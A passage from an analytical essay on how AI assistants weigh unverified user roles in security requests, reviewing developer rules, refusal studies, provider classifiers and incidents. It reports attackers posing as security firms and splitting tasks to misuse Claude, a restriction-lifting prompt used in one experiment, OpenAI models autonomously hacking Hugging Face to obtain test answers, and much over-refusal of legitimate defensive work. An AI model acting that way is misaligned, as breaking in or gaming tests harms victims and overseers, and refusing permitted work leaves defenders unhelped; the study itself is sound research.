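The odds don't include this effect because it changes B. In the example, the claim raises the odds to 1 to 333, which is too high when H is 500 times B. But if knowing the user's role makes the answer twice as useful to honest users and no more useful to attackers, the limit moves from 1 to 500 to 1 to 250, and the assistant should answer. The assumption that attackers gain nothing is plausible for an explanation written around the developer's own code, but it fails for a more reliable exploit, which is more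 useful to honest users and attackers alike.

When a person lies to get help, part of the blame for what he does with it shifts from the assistant to him, just as a patient who forges a prescription takes some of the blame off the pharmacist. This is a good reason to judge the assistant and its provider less harshly. But it doesn't make the answer safer, because the owner of the attacked router suffers the same harm whoever is to blame. Blame reduces H only if it deters the liar, and it does little to deter someone anonymous.

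Refusals may also prevent less harm than they appear to. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can use models without safety training, while defenders, who have to follow their organisations' rules, are left with models that refuse. To the extent that attackers have equally good alternatives, helping one by mistake adds little harm, so the assistant has less reason to doubt a user's stated role. The argument is weaker where the assistant is much better than anything else an attacker could use.

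### Reasons to discount them

An honest user typically states his role once, but an attacker can try again with a different one. If each invented role had a 10% chance of working and the attempts were independent, twenty attempts would give him about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An assistant that sees each conversation separately has no record of the earlier attempts.

Letting claims count also rewards people for knowing what to say. An experienced attacker knows the profession's vocabulary, while a student with a good reason to ask may have no title to offer. Linder and colleagues give an example in which three leading models refused a request that openly stated a malicious purpose but complied with one that differed only in its introduction. Attackers can avoid that refusal by leaving the purpose out, so it stops only those who admit what they are doing.

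Models may already have learned to distrust claims of authority. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused requests from student defenders at a security competition more often, on average, when the requests mentioned authorisation. They suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned that attackers often make false claims of this kind. Under the second explanation, models would be doing what the worked example describes, treating the claim as one that attackers make more often than defenders do. But everyone in the competition was a legitimate user, so the data can't show how often attackers make such claims or whether the suspicion is justified.

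A false role can help an attacker misuse an AI assistant, as a spying campaign in 2025 showed. In November of that year, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They succeeded against a small number of targets before Anthropic detected the activity and banned the accounts.

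Besides claiming a false role, the operators divided the work into smaller requests. Linder and colleagues use the case to show how requests that each contribute little can add up to a serious attack. Together, the role and the division made each request look like an ordinary part of a security job. It is unclear from the published account whether either would have been enough alone.

The case also shows the limits of judging a claim from inside a conversation. Defensive testing of thirty organisations is ordinary work for a security firm, and the requests would look much the same if the story were true. A real firm would have had each organisation's consent, but Claude could not check this from what the operators told it. The harm was also far greater than one answer to one question would cause. H should therefore be much larger for an assistant that carries out a long series of tasks than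 for one that explains a flaw, and a claim that anyone can make should have correspondingly less influence.

### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

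The chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them, is the part of OpenAI's Model Spec that matters most for roles. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), compares the revision with the earlier version and finds both the chain of command and the absolute prohibitions fundamentally unchanged. In the earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from developers (the businesses called deployers here), then those from users. Guidelines come last, and a model can set them aside because of context alone.

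A declared role arrives in a user's message, so it has a user's authority. It can shift a guideline, such as one on how technical an answer should be, but it can't lift a root rule. Under the 2025 text, the model should assume positive intent when a request is ambiguous, but this assumption may never override higher-level instructions. Under the same text, the model shouldn't let a user's arguments change how it interprets higher-ranking rules.

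A role that the deployer vouches for carries more authority than one that only the user states. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer tells the model that the user is a 9th-grade algebra student who should get hints and no full solutions. When the user orders the model to ignore this and solve the problem, the model is supposed to keep giving hints, relying on the developer's description even though it can't check the user's age or school year.

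This example uses a role to restrict help, which is safer than using one to unlock it. A developer can't unlock content that a root rule prohibits, even with a system message that announces a "safety testing mode". The red lines in the 2025 text include the creation of cyber weapons, so a bank could not get the assistant to provide them by describing all its users as security staff.

The chain of command determines whose instructions prevail, but not whose statements are true. The 2025 text prohibits an assistant working on its own from hacking unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. A user can instruct the assistant to test a system, but the instruction can't establish that the system's owner agreed.

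A developer's statement has a similar weakness. OpenAI defines a developer as a customer of its API, the service through which programs use the model, and notes that the model can't tell whether there is a separate end user. An attacker with API access can therefore write his own standing instructions and vouch for himself. A developer's statement makes an attack less likely only to the extent that the provider knows who the developer is, or that the developer controls who can reach the assistant.

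Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context and choosing the response that would be best across the whole group. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse them. Others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large.

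Under these rules, a user's stated reasons can move the decision in either direction. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the maximum dose of a medicine. Claude may give more latitude if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people also pose as doctors to get around its limits. Deployers, which the constitution calls "operators", can give users more trust than usual, but never more than the operators have themselves. The constitution also tells Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions that make it more cautious. This makes sense because an attacker has little to gain from a false claim that gets him less help.

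Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a formula for weighing an unverified role statement. Hard cases still depend on the model's judgment, as when a stranger with a plausible role asks for a working exploit. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists claims of authority among the open questions. He also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

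A company's models also don't always follow its written rules. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier Model Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour in the Spec, from safety to tone, so a model's handling of role claims could be considerably better or worse.

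## How models respond when users state a role or authorisation

An assistant could reasonably ignore an unverified role, or even count it against the user, depending on how many attackers make the same claim. In most tests so far, users who stated a profession or said they had permission got about as much help as they did without the claim, or less. However, one 2026 model gave more help with risky requests when users explained themselves. Few of these tests change only the stated role, and the most detailed one used models from 2024.

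### Student defenders at a competition

Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI studied requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers authorise all of this activity, so the students' requests were legitimate and any refusal was a false refusal.

The data consist of 2,390 exchanges, each with one request and one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't help", a reference to policies or a warning about misuse. It found 291 refusals (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%).

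Other keyword searches checked whether a request used attack vocabulary ("exploit", "payload", "shell" and eight other terms) and whether it mentioned authorisation, such as by saying the student was on the "blue team", the defending side. Models refused requests with either feature more often.

| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
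| Statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Statement of authorisation, in requests with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Refusal rates also varied by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

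The 43.8% refusal rate for hardening is odd, because hardening is about the most purely defensive task on the list. It is odder still because the hardening requests contained none of the keywords for malware, vulnerabilities or incidents. The program checked for those three categories before hardening and put each request in the first category it matched. The number of hardening requests may have been small, since 43.8% could be as few as 7 refusals out of 16.

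### How many exchanges lie behind the figures

The published rates are enough to estimate how many students mentioned authorisation. If s is the share of exchanges with such a statement, the overall refusal rate must be a weighted average of the two groups:

21.8 × s + 11.6 × (1 − s) = 12.2

This gives s = 0.6 ÷ 10.2, or roughly 6%. That is about 140 exchanges, of which the models refused about 30.

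By the same calculation, about 5% of exchanges, or around 120, contained attack vocabulary. The refusal rate for these was 50.0% when the user also mentioned authorisation, 28.7% when they didn't, and 30.5% overall, which implies that about 8% of them, or around ten exchanges, mentioned authorisation. The highest refusal rate in the table is therefore probably five refusals out of ten. If the true rate were 28.7%, five or more refusals out of ten would still happen about one time in eight. The 50% figure is too weak to support the claim that mentioning authorisation makes models more likely to refuse requests with attack vocabulary.

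The comparison of 21.8% with 11.6% is based on more data. Campbell and colleagues report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but their test assumes that the exchanges are independent. It is unclear whether they are, because the paper gives 2,390 as the number of both "prompts" and "conversations".

The 2,390 figure must be the number of answers. If 2,390 prompts had each gone to all three models, there would be 7,170 answers, and 12.2% of those would be about 875 refusals instead of 291. The average of the three models' refusal rates is 12.1%, almost the same as the overall rate, so each model probably gave about a third of the answers. The researchers could have either divided 2,390 different prompts among the models or sent about 800 prompts to all three.

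If all three models received the same prompts, the 140 or so exchanges that mention authorisation come from fewer than 50 prompts, and the ten that also use attack vocabulary come from three or four. Three models' answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, because an unusually alarming prompt can make all three more likely to refuse. The result would then be less certain than the reported test suggests.

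The label "authorisation" is also broad, covering "our network", "our system" and "competition" as well as "authorized" and "training exercise". A student who wrote that something was wrong with "our network" would count as having claimed permission, even though she was only describing the problem.

The search for refusals has a similar weakness. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program flagged 50%. The researchers and the program agreed on 80% of the answers. One of the program's patterns is "could be used for", so it can flag an answer that gives full help and then adds a warning. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their refusal rates as upper bounds. If models add more warnings when a user mentions permission, some of the gap between 21.8% and 11.6% comes from warnings rather than refusals.

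### Removing the statement

Even if models reliably refused more often when users mentioned authorisation, that would not show that the mention caused the refusals. Students may explain themselves mainly when they know a request sounds bad, so the models could be reacting to the request rather than the explanation.

Campbell and colleagues therefore instructed a language model to reword the prompts, removing any sign of authorisation or affiliation while keeping the technical aim and any attack vocabulary. On the same tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 30 refusals to about 19 on the estimate above. This closed roughly four-fifths of the gap with the other requests, so the statement itself seems to have caused most of the extra refusals.

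The experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but a flaw in its design could account for part of the fall in refusals. The paper describes rewording the prompts that the models had refused. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some refused prompts would succeed on a second attempt even if unchanged. If the accepted prompts were not also retried, the refusal rate could not have risen. Resending the refused prompts unchanged would have checked for this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

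The rewording could also change more than the authorisation. In the published example, a student asked Llama for a tool that tries default passwords on a network's web applications, to train a team for a "cybersecurity competition try-out". Llama refused. The reworded request described the event as a "cybersecurity challenge" and the purpose as improving "our skills", and Llama provided an outline. Both versions describe practice for a contest. For the study's purposes, they differ mainly because the list of authorisation terms includes "competition" but not "challenge".

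Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may cause refusals because it marks the request as sensitive or because it resembles a known trick. If the justification only draws attention to the risk, other remarks that do so should also cause refusals, even when they claim nothing. If the model has learned to recognise a trick, the effect should be limited to the kinds of claim that attackers make, and more obvious tricks should cause at least as many refusals. The competition data can't distinguish between these explanations.

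### What predicts a refusal

The researchers also tested how well different facts about an exchange predict whether the model refused. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Information given to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt embeddings and all labels | 0.842 |
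| Prompt embeddings alone | 0.827 |
| All labels | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack vocabulary and authorisation | 0.572 |
| Task | 0.569 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The embeddings predicted refusals far better than the labels for attack vocabulary and authorisation did. Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. Models had refused an average of 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an accepted one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to something harmful, and don't simply react to certain words.

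This is plausible, but vocabulary and authorisation score low partly because they are rare. On the estimates above, about nine in ten exchanges contain neither, so these two labels can't help the predictor rank most requests. A statement of authorisation could have a strong effect on the few requests that contain it and still predict little overall. The score for embeddings may be too high if the same prompt went to several models and its copies ended up in both the training and test data.

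### The same question with and without a profession

A cleaner test is to ask a model the same question with and without a stated role. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) does this for criminal law, where harmless questions often mention violence and other crimes. It tests four small models that a court or law firm can run on its own computers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Apertus 8B and Qwen 3 8B. No outside filter could interfere, and the settings removed most of the random variation between answers.

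One study tested models on 1,000 questions from OR-Bench that sound harmful but are harmless. OR-Bench is a collection built to measure false refusals. The models received each question alone, then with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer, and then with a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. The legal roles raised refusal rates by a factor of 2 to 20 in every model except Qwen, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions with no stated role and changed little. On average, the more senior role led to more refusals.

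Kucherenko and colleagues also tried a fourth version, with a standard text telling the model to ignore its restrictions. Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the user politely stated a legal role than when the user included this text. This seems to count against the idea that models refuse because they mistake a role for a trick, since an actual trick led to fewer refusals. But the text is designed to make models comply, so it may have prevented some refusals even if the models recognised it as a trick.

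The effect on real documents varied by model and language. The researchers asked the models to extract key information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, which is ordinary work for a supreme court lawyer. In English, the supreme court role raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen almost never refused with or without it. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. When a model's reaction to the same role varies this much by language, that reaction is hard to interpret as a judgment about whether the user is telling the truth.

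The experiment doesn't include a user who claims an unrelated job, such as gardener, so we can't tell from it whether models react to legal authority or to any personal introduction. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Adding a biography of the user raised refusals of harmless tasks from 19.3% to 27.8% in Claude Haiku 4.5, from 27.8% to 38.1% in Claude Opus 4.5, and from 11.4% to 13.1% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A disclosure about the user's mental health raised them further. Some of the apparent distrust of professional claims may therefore be a reaction to personal details in general.

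A user's stated profession affects a model's internal activity. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports an experiment that added a single sentence with the user's job to professional questions and measured how strongly the model's internal activity represented expertise. For nearly all professions, the measure was higher when the job was relevant to the question. The experiment did not test refusals, but it suggests that a model may represent a user's stated role internally even when the role makes no difference to a refusal.

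A statement of permission can also make a model's answer worse without causing an open refusal. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B to patch 59 known flaws in Java programs. The model produced 32 usable patches when they described the task as ordinary code review, 13 when they added that it was an authorised security review, and 8 when they used professional security vocabulary. Only two patches passed every test, both from the ordinary wording.

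This is striking because a patch is what a defender most needs and gives an attacker little. "Usable" means that the answer contained a patch the researchers' software could extract, so the decline may include badly formatted answers as well as refusals. The effects on other tasks were smaller and went in both directions. Gemma's accuracy in identifying the type of weakness fell from 23.0% with ordinary wording to 17.25% with the authorised wording, while Qwen 3.6 27B's rose from 12.0% to 14.5%. Almost all the answers to these questions were usable, so counting refusals would not have revealed the changes.

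### Introductions and earlier conversation

Frontier models also react to how a user introduces a request. In the example from Linder and colleagues, three of them refused to search for passwords and delete logs in a company's cloud storage when the preamble stated a malicious purpose, but accepted the same request with a different preamble. Linder and colleagues don't name the models or say how many times they tried each version.

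The example shows that admitting bad intentions reduces help, but not that claiming a profession increases it. It is more worrying that the models agreed to the version without that admission, since the experts who rated it saw limited defensive value and a moderate risk of serious harm. Linder and colleagues contrast this with a request to get around a website's protections and collect its users' posts, which three frontier models refused. The models were stricter about copying posts than about taking passwords and hiding the evidence. Examples like these are part of the argument for judging requests by their technical content.

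Earlier turns in the conversation matter too. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents 3R-Bench, which contains 150 real questions from a public security forum. Three experts sorted the questions into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests, and the researchers put them to eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude 4.6. Unlike Campbell and colleagues' program, their scoring separates refusals, partial help, full help and blocks by the provider.

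The eight models gave 400 answers to the ambiguous requests in each condition. They gave full help 75.3% of the time when the request came on its own, 57.8% when the conversation already contained an apparent refusal, and 81.0% when it contained an apparent acceptance. The drop after a refusal is more reliable than the increase after an acceptance, because only the drop reappeared when the researchers repeated part of the experiment several times.

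Of the 400 answers to ambiguous requests sent on their own, only 9 were refusals, 76 gave partial help and 14 were provider blocks. A study that recorded only refusals would therefore miss most of the cases in which these models held something back. An earlier refusal barely affected benign requests, and 397 of 400 still got full help.

The models were less helpful overall in longer conversations that approached the task in stages. On a set of 75 requests from all three groups, the share of answers giving full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Even for benign requests, the number fell from 199 out of 200 answers to 180. Six of the eight models became less helpful, while the other two became more helpful.

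These results matter for a defender who states her role only after a refusal, which is when many people would think of doing so. That refusal alone may make the model less willing to help. Yang and colleagues did not test whether explaining her role at that point would make up for it.

### Claims to be the model's developer

Some claims are so unlikely that models reject them outright. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user had helped build them. Unlike the developer who writes router firmware, this user claims authority over the model itself. All five models rejected the bare claim.

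Identity checks that a model improvises during a conversation are unreliable because it has no outside evidence to compare the answers with. In Abbas and Xu's tests, whether a model accepted the claimed identity did not change what the user could obtain. That is reassuring, but for two of the models the evidence is their own answers when the researchers asked whether the user's status made a difference, and models can describe their own behaviour wrongly.

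The result is weak evidence about ordinary professional roles. Hardly anyone who talks to a model helped to build it, so a model can reject everyone who claims to have done so and rarely be wrong. But many people who ask about vulnerabilities really are security analysts, and rejecting everyone who claims to be one would often be a mistake.

### Tests on current models

The benchmark *CyberDualEval* includes the closest thing to a role test on current models. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 vulnerable programs and three jobs for each: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. They then repeated the requests with four introductions, which presented the user as a student with a lab assignment, a security engineer on the software's own team, a penetration tester with written authorisation from a client, or a researcher running a benchmark.

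The benchmark counts every explanation as safe to give and every working exploit as risky. A proof of concept can be either, depending on how much work it leaves for an attacker. The published composition of the 50 tasks implies 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones.

The introductions made little difference for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model, but they made Claude Opus 5.5 less helpful. It complied with 39 safe requests (53.4%) without an introduction and between 27 and 37 (37.0% to 50.7%) with one, depending on the introduction. It refused every risky request with or without an introduction, so explaining the context only reduced the help honest users got.

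By contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests when they came with an introduction. It refused 42 (54.5%) without one and between 16 (20.8%) and 39 (50.6%) with one. Honest users with safe requests had little to gain from this, because the model seems to have refused only about two of those without an introduction.

Whether Terra's change is a mistake depends on who was asking. A penetration tester with a client's written permission may well need a working exploit, and the benchmark would still count a refusal as correct. But Terra had no way to check the permission, and an attacker could make the same claim. Terra's change is the only clear case in these studies of a model giving risky help because of unverified context.

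Saebo and colleagues ran each request once, so a difference of two or three requests may be chance. Besides the role, the introductions describe a test environment, a purpose and what the user will do with the results, so the experiment can't show how much of any change came from the role.

Doubt about the user's honesty can't explain all the false refusals in such tests. In *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on requests that need permission, the system running the agent supplies the authorisation, so the model doesn't have to rely on the user's claim. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused 98–100% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones. Supplying the authorisation information raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on authorised requests from 31.9% to 60.0%. Models sometimes refused authorised requests because the data were sensitive,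 without mentioning permission.

No published test appears to have given current models the same security question from a consumer, an analyst, a developer and a trainer and compared the help each received. Saebo and colleagues' security engineer is fairly close to an analyst, but their student receives training rather than giving it. There seem to be no measurements for consumers or trainers. It is therefore unknown whether someone who says she is a home user gets a less complete account of her router's flaw, or whether a trainer who wants to demonstrate the attack gets more help than someone who gives no reason.

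Such a test would not be hard to build. Researchers would ask a model the same question about the same flaw with each stated role, with an unrelated profession and with no role, and repeat each version several times. They would test requests for the public advisory, an explanation of the flaw and a working exploit separately, because a role could affect one and not the others. They would also have to count partial answers, which made up most of the withheld help in 3R-Bench.

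Finally, it would have to record which part of the system refused. In the main run of CyberDualEval, 5,614 refusals were recorded for models available only through their makers' services. Provider filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of these, and the models themselves declined the other 28 times. A test that looked only at the final result would therefore mostly measure how the filters react to a stated role.

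## Automatic screening that ignores what users say about themselves

Provider filters caused nearly all the refusals in CyberDualEval. Such filters are often classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems. They can block a request even when the user's explanation would have led the model to answer it.

### What a classifier reads and does

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory, web search results and material from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a block with text she didn't write, such as a log file that contains an attacker's commands. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 also has a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes on anything it flags.

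The classifier reads the user's stated role along with the rest of the text. But Anthropic's published categories describe activities, such as developing an exploit, and make no exception for people who say they do this for a living. Anthropic acknowledges that whether work is legitimate or harmful often depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It still blocks the riskier activities, until it has better ways to limit them to people it knows to be trustworthy.

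What users say can still count against them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rules out any request with stated malicious intent, even for approved security professionals. An honest introduction might also count against them by adding security terms to the text. For example, "I'm a penetration tester" names an activity on Anthropic's high-risk list. This could be why introductions made Opus 5.5 less helpful in Saebo and colleagues' tests, although they didn't check this explanation.

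After a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse before the model answers, cut the answer off partway, or send the request to a weaker model. It can also pause the conversation until the user edits the message or starts a new session. Some systems also restrict the user's account.

### Anthropic's categories and the weaker model

Anthropic introduced automatic blocking of risky security requests with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It had given a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, and wanted to test the safeguards on a less capable model before releasing a model similar to Mythos Preview to the public.

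The screening distinguishes prohibited uses from high-risk dual-use work. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have little or no legitimate defensive purpose, while high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, does have one. The classifiers block both by default, and an approved application lifts only the block on dual-use work.

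Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of defenders received with some safeguards removed. Fable 5 added the fallback to a weaker model. When the classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until she switches back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again. Businesses that use Fable 5 through the API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, the model stops when a request is flagged.

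A fallback hurts an honest user less than a refusal, because she loses only the difference between the two models' answers. But Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers, which block exploit work by default. If the firmware developer asks Fable 5 for an exploit to test her router, Fable 5 will probably pass the request to Opus 4.8, and she may get no help from either model.

The fallback removes most of Fable 5's advantage in security work. Anthropic found that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers kept sending those tasks to Opus 4.8. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports a test by the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly in which all 181 offensive steps went to Opus 4.8.

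For Fable 5, Anthropic expanded its two categories to four. The router examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Category | Anthropic's examples | Intended response | In the router's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, destroying data, evading security software | Block | A program that spreads from router to router |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks | Block | A script that extracts the password |
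| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction | A search for exposed routers online |
| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering, questions about past vulnerabilities | Allow | An explanation of the flaw and the remedy |

Oddly, sorting by activity puts the developer's script for her own test bench in a stricter category than a burglar's search for other people's routers. The search does less harm by itself, and the classifier cannot verify that the developer owns the router she wants to attack.

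Anthropic also blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, as what it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a security request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have narrower screening. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities among the requests that may fall back to Opus 4.8. Users can still scan source code with the newer models. This roughly favours owners, who usually have their product's source code, while an outsider may have only the compiled program. But it does little to protect open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

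### OpenAI's checks on ordinary accounts

OpenAI announced similar monitoring in February 2026. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that while it adjusted these measures, they might affect developers and security professionals. By April, OpenAI was sending requests flagged in Codex, its coding assistant, to the less capable GPT-5.2 and notifying the user, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

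Some flagged requests to GPT-5.6 wait while an automated system checks them further. The answer then continues, or the user sees a message saying the content can't be shown. OpenAI lets users retry with a faster, weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and says this control won't switch models without telling them. In July, however, Vaughan (2026) still described automatic rerouting from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2.

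OpenAI's system also considers the user's recent activity. After many potentially risky requests, it may temporarily check everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. An honest penetration tester could easily make that many risky requests in a normal working day. Her account looks more suspicious as she does more of her job with the assistant, and telling the assistant about her job doesn't reset the count of risky requests.

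When people use the models through the API, one user's suspicious activity can affect others. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to the models if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If the customer labels each end user with a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. The identifier shows which user sent a request, but not what that user's job is.

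### What the screening cost defenders

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Graham Helton (2026) describes running into Anthropic's new screening in April 2026 after asking Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git hooks. Git hooks are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, for instance when a developer saves a change. Attackers can hide commands in them, so the question was relevant to attacks, but it was still about configuration options.

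Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. It linked to an application for security professionals and suggested an older model if the refusals continued. The wording sounds more accusing than the *Usage Policy* itself, which says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later, on the understanding that approval would not unlock things like ransomware. Helton reports that Claude Code then wrote ransomware for him anyway. If so, the safeguards blocked a question about configuration options but allowed ransomware, one of the clearest examples of a prohibited use.

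The broader screening on Fable 5 drew complaints within days of its release. Varin Khera, of the security company SECStrike.ai, told Mitchell (2026, *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*) that terms central to routine defence, such as "CVE" and "impact analysis", frequently sent his company's requests to Opus 4.8. In July, O'Connor (2026, *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*) described several weeks of testing with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia. Roccia compared the guardrails to a cement wall, because even tiny security-related questions, and some unrelated ones, sent the session back to Opus. Neither complaint includes figures for how many legitimate requests were made and how many of them were blocked.

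Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Khera described this as a reported false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but it counts correct and mistaken triggers together and includes the many users who never ask about security. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that security teams are not a representative sample.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of sessions concern security, and that the safeguards trigger in 90% of those and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is then

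0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.046

or 4.6%. A company could truthfully report a rate below 5% while nearly every security professional ran into the safeguards.

Outside testers found very different rates of fallback and refusal for different kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks in a general set of tests by Artificial Analysis. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Test questions can involve more offensive security than a defender's daily work, so the Vals AI figure is probably too high for ordinary use.

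### The responders at Hugging Face

The most serious reported case happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* later identified the intruder as OpenAI's models, which were trying to get the answers to a test of hacking ability.

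Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required sending large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control system, and the providers' guardrails blocked these requests.

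The responders instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and running the model on their own servers kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gives the same account of the blocked work and the replacement.

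Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name the models that blocked the work, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. According to a first-person account that the security company PromptArmor reproduced, the two models refused "a large part of that work", so they may have helped with some of it.

These were probably false refusals by Anthropic's categories, since its list of benign uses includes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering. But the classifiers screen whatever the model reads, and the logs contained the same commands an attacker would type. It's unclear whether the responders explained who they were, though any explanation would have been a few lines beside thousands of lines of attack code.

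Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident, but it also said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less conciliatory. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His business depends on open models, but his team did have this problem.

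SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, blamed the lack of a verified path for incident responders. She overstated this, because Anthropic and OpenAI both already took applications from security professionals. But Anthropic's programme covered only Opus and Sonnet at the time, and it aimed to decide within two business days, so a team that first applied during a weekend break-in would have had its answer after the weekend.

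### The case for a uniform default

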